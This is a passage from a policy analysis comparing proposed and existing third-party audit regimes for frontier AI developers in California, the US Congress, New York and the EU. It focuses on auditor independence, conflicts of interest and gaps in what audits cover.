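SB 813 is closer to an approval scheme. By January 2028 the state must publish criteria for IVOs' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. The law defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so it favours organisations that can both test and audit. But an IVO need not perform compliance audits, so a specialist tester could also join. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers would benefit from easy tests.

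Nobody has to hire an IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

### Two checks under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside checking, depending on a developer's size:

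- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions were adequate.

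Both groups would also have to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess whether a model will exceed a risk threshold and whether safeguards work. These assessments would normally mean testing, but the bill doesn't specify who may do it.

The bill therefore separates compliance audits from adequacy assessments but doesn't require different organisations to do them. A developer could apparently hire one firm to test its model, audit its compliance and serve as its IVO. The firm would then have to judge whether its own tests had assessed the risk well enough. The bill bars the developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but this would not clearly prevent the arrangement, because the bill expressly lets the developer pay for the audit.

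The immunity could even encourage firms to combine the two roles. It protects a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, but it doesn't protect an unlicensed compliance auditor. A firm worried about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to get an IVO licence before auditing the same developer's compliance. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters intended this.

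Applicants for an IVO licence would have to demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry, not just from one developer. This would be difficult if developers supply most of an IVO's income. The bill would require IVOs to report their sources of funding, and it leaves the details of the independence requirement to regulations. The regulations would have to specify, for example, whether Irregular could qualify when developers pay it for security tests, and whether METR's free tokens count as a tie.

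The subcontracting rule follows the lead-auditor model. An IVO could hire a specialist to attack a model's safeguards but would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and the specialist would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications. The IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not persuade the IVO to soften a submitted report before officials saw it, though it could still lobby the IVO while the report was being written.

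#### A standard that tests can't settle

The IVO would judge whether the anticipated benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a model will probably help researchers develop drugs that save 5,000 lives, but has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the benefits seem to outweigh the risk. A tester could help estimate how much the model would assist an attacker, but tests of dangerous abilities wouldn't show how many lives the drugs will save. Someone would also have to decide whether to give a small chance of a huge disaster more weight than its expected loss.

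Most of this work is what Shlegeris calls evidence analysis. It could suit an IVO that commissions tests from others and weighs the results itself. But the licence applicant must also propose its own benchmarks and methods, which would favour an organisation with testing experience. The government would set a very general goal and approve each IVO's plan for measuring it, so private firms would write much of the practical standard.

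#### How the earlier draft differed

The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, indicates that under the June draft one licensed IVO would have both audited a large developer's compliance and judged whether its framework was adequate. That arrangement doesn't settle who would run the tests.

Under the draft, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was then called, would have both licensed IVOs and tested models itself, so the same body would have been overseer and public tester. The FRONTIER Act moves licensing to a new under secretary for AI security, but this official would work in the Commerce Department, as the centre does. The draft would have authorised more funding, at $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its reported budget.

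Both texts would override some state laws. The draft's override would have ended after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. The Act would stop states from imposing new outside-audit duties on developers, so it would probably displace the Illinois requirement and prevent New York from adopting its own. Parts of AB 1405 might survive because most of its duties fall on auditors.

Rubio-Licht reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing setting up an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokers. Such a body would both write standards and test models against them, and its independence would depend on how much control the developers kept.

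### New York's verifier

New York's bill would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier" on whether a developer followed its safety framework. The verifier would also identify vague parts of the framework, check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and look for public statements about catastrophic risk that conflicted with its findings. For example, a developer's claim to customers that it had tested every model would face scrutiny even if the audit were narrow.

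The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, so the developer could not put the good news first. The summary would have to leave out trade secrets and information that could harm security, but officials could inspect the unredacted report.

Under the bill, developers could choose any verifier until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they would need a verifier accredited by the state. To be accredited, a verifier would need people who know corporate compliance and people who know frontier model safety, some of whom could be contractors. The bill therefore favours a mixed team like those Brundage proposes. It doesn't specifically stop a verifier from judging its own earlier test, but the state could forbid this, and could also bar the verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers for a time.

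### Private testers and a public auditor in Europe

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to let independent outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, which the AI Act calls systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office checks whether developers comply with the law. This reverses the arrangement in which government tests models and private firms check the paperwork.

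The Code lets a developer skip outside testing in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. The second is when the developer looked early enough for a qualified evaluator but could not find one. A public call lasting 20 business days is one acceptable way to look. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

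The second exception is reasonable when so few testers exist, but a developer could qualify for it by offering unattractive terms. Good testers might decline if the developer gave them one week, no view of the model's reasoning and no right to publish. A public record of the terms offered would help the Commission distinguish a real shortage of testers from an offer that no careful tester would accept.

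Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The AI Act applies to developers whether they sign or not. It lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Its evaluators therefore depend less on developers' cooperation than the UK institute's staff, who test only what developers allow.

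The Commission's rules on ties to AI companies are stricter than the Code's. Under the Code, an evaluator must not depend on or be controlled by the developer it tests, whereas an expert appointed by the Commission must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A firm that earns fees from Google could perhaps test an OpenAI model under the Code but would struggle to qualify as the Commission's expert on the same model. The Commission can draw these experts from its scientific panel, whose members must also publish declarations of their interests.

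In the EU, the Commission can both test a model and judge whether its developer complied with the law. If the Commission's test missed a danger, its officials might be slow to admit that a developer they had cleared was in breach. Private evaluators hired under the Code would provide a second set of results, as long as they used different methods.

### When there is little to audit

Rules on who may audit are of little use if the law doesn't also address what audits should test, because a licensed verifier with no conflicts of interest could still run an irrelevant test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It adds that evaluations often fail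 to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks are most important.

New York City's law on hiring tools, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, shows how narrow a required audit can be. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, for example, the ratio is 0.6, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

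The city's rules on independence are fairly strict. An auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a tool's scores along with other information can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and it doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone.

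*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, under 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have used no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or ignored the law, and an outsider could not tell which. The strict rules for auditors did little good because employers could decide that they had nothing to audit.

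The laws use revenue, spending and computing power to identify frontier developers, so these developers would have less freedom to decide whether they need an audit. But they would still write most of what the auditor checks. To address this, the FRONTIER Act sets minimum contents for frameworks and has an IVO judge the frameworks of the largest developers. New York's verifier could say that a promise was too vague to check but could not make the developer improve it.

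The revenue thresholds leave another gap. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing would be exempt from the audit in Illinois and from both the audit and the IVO under the FRONTIER Act. Even if used only inside the company, its models could be as dangerous as those of a competitor with millions of customers.
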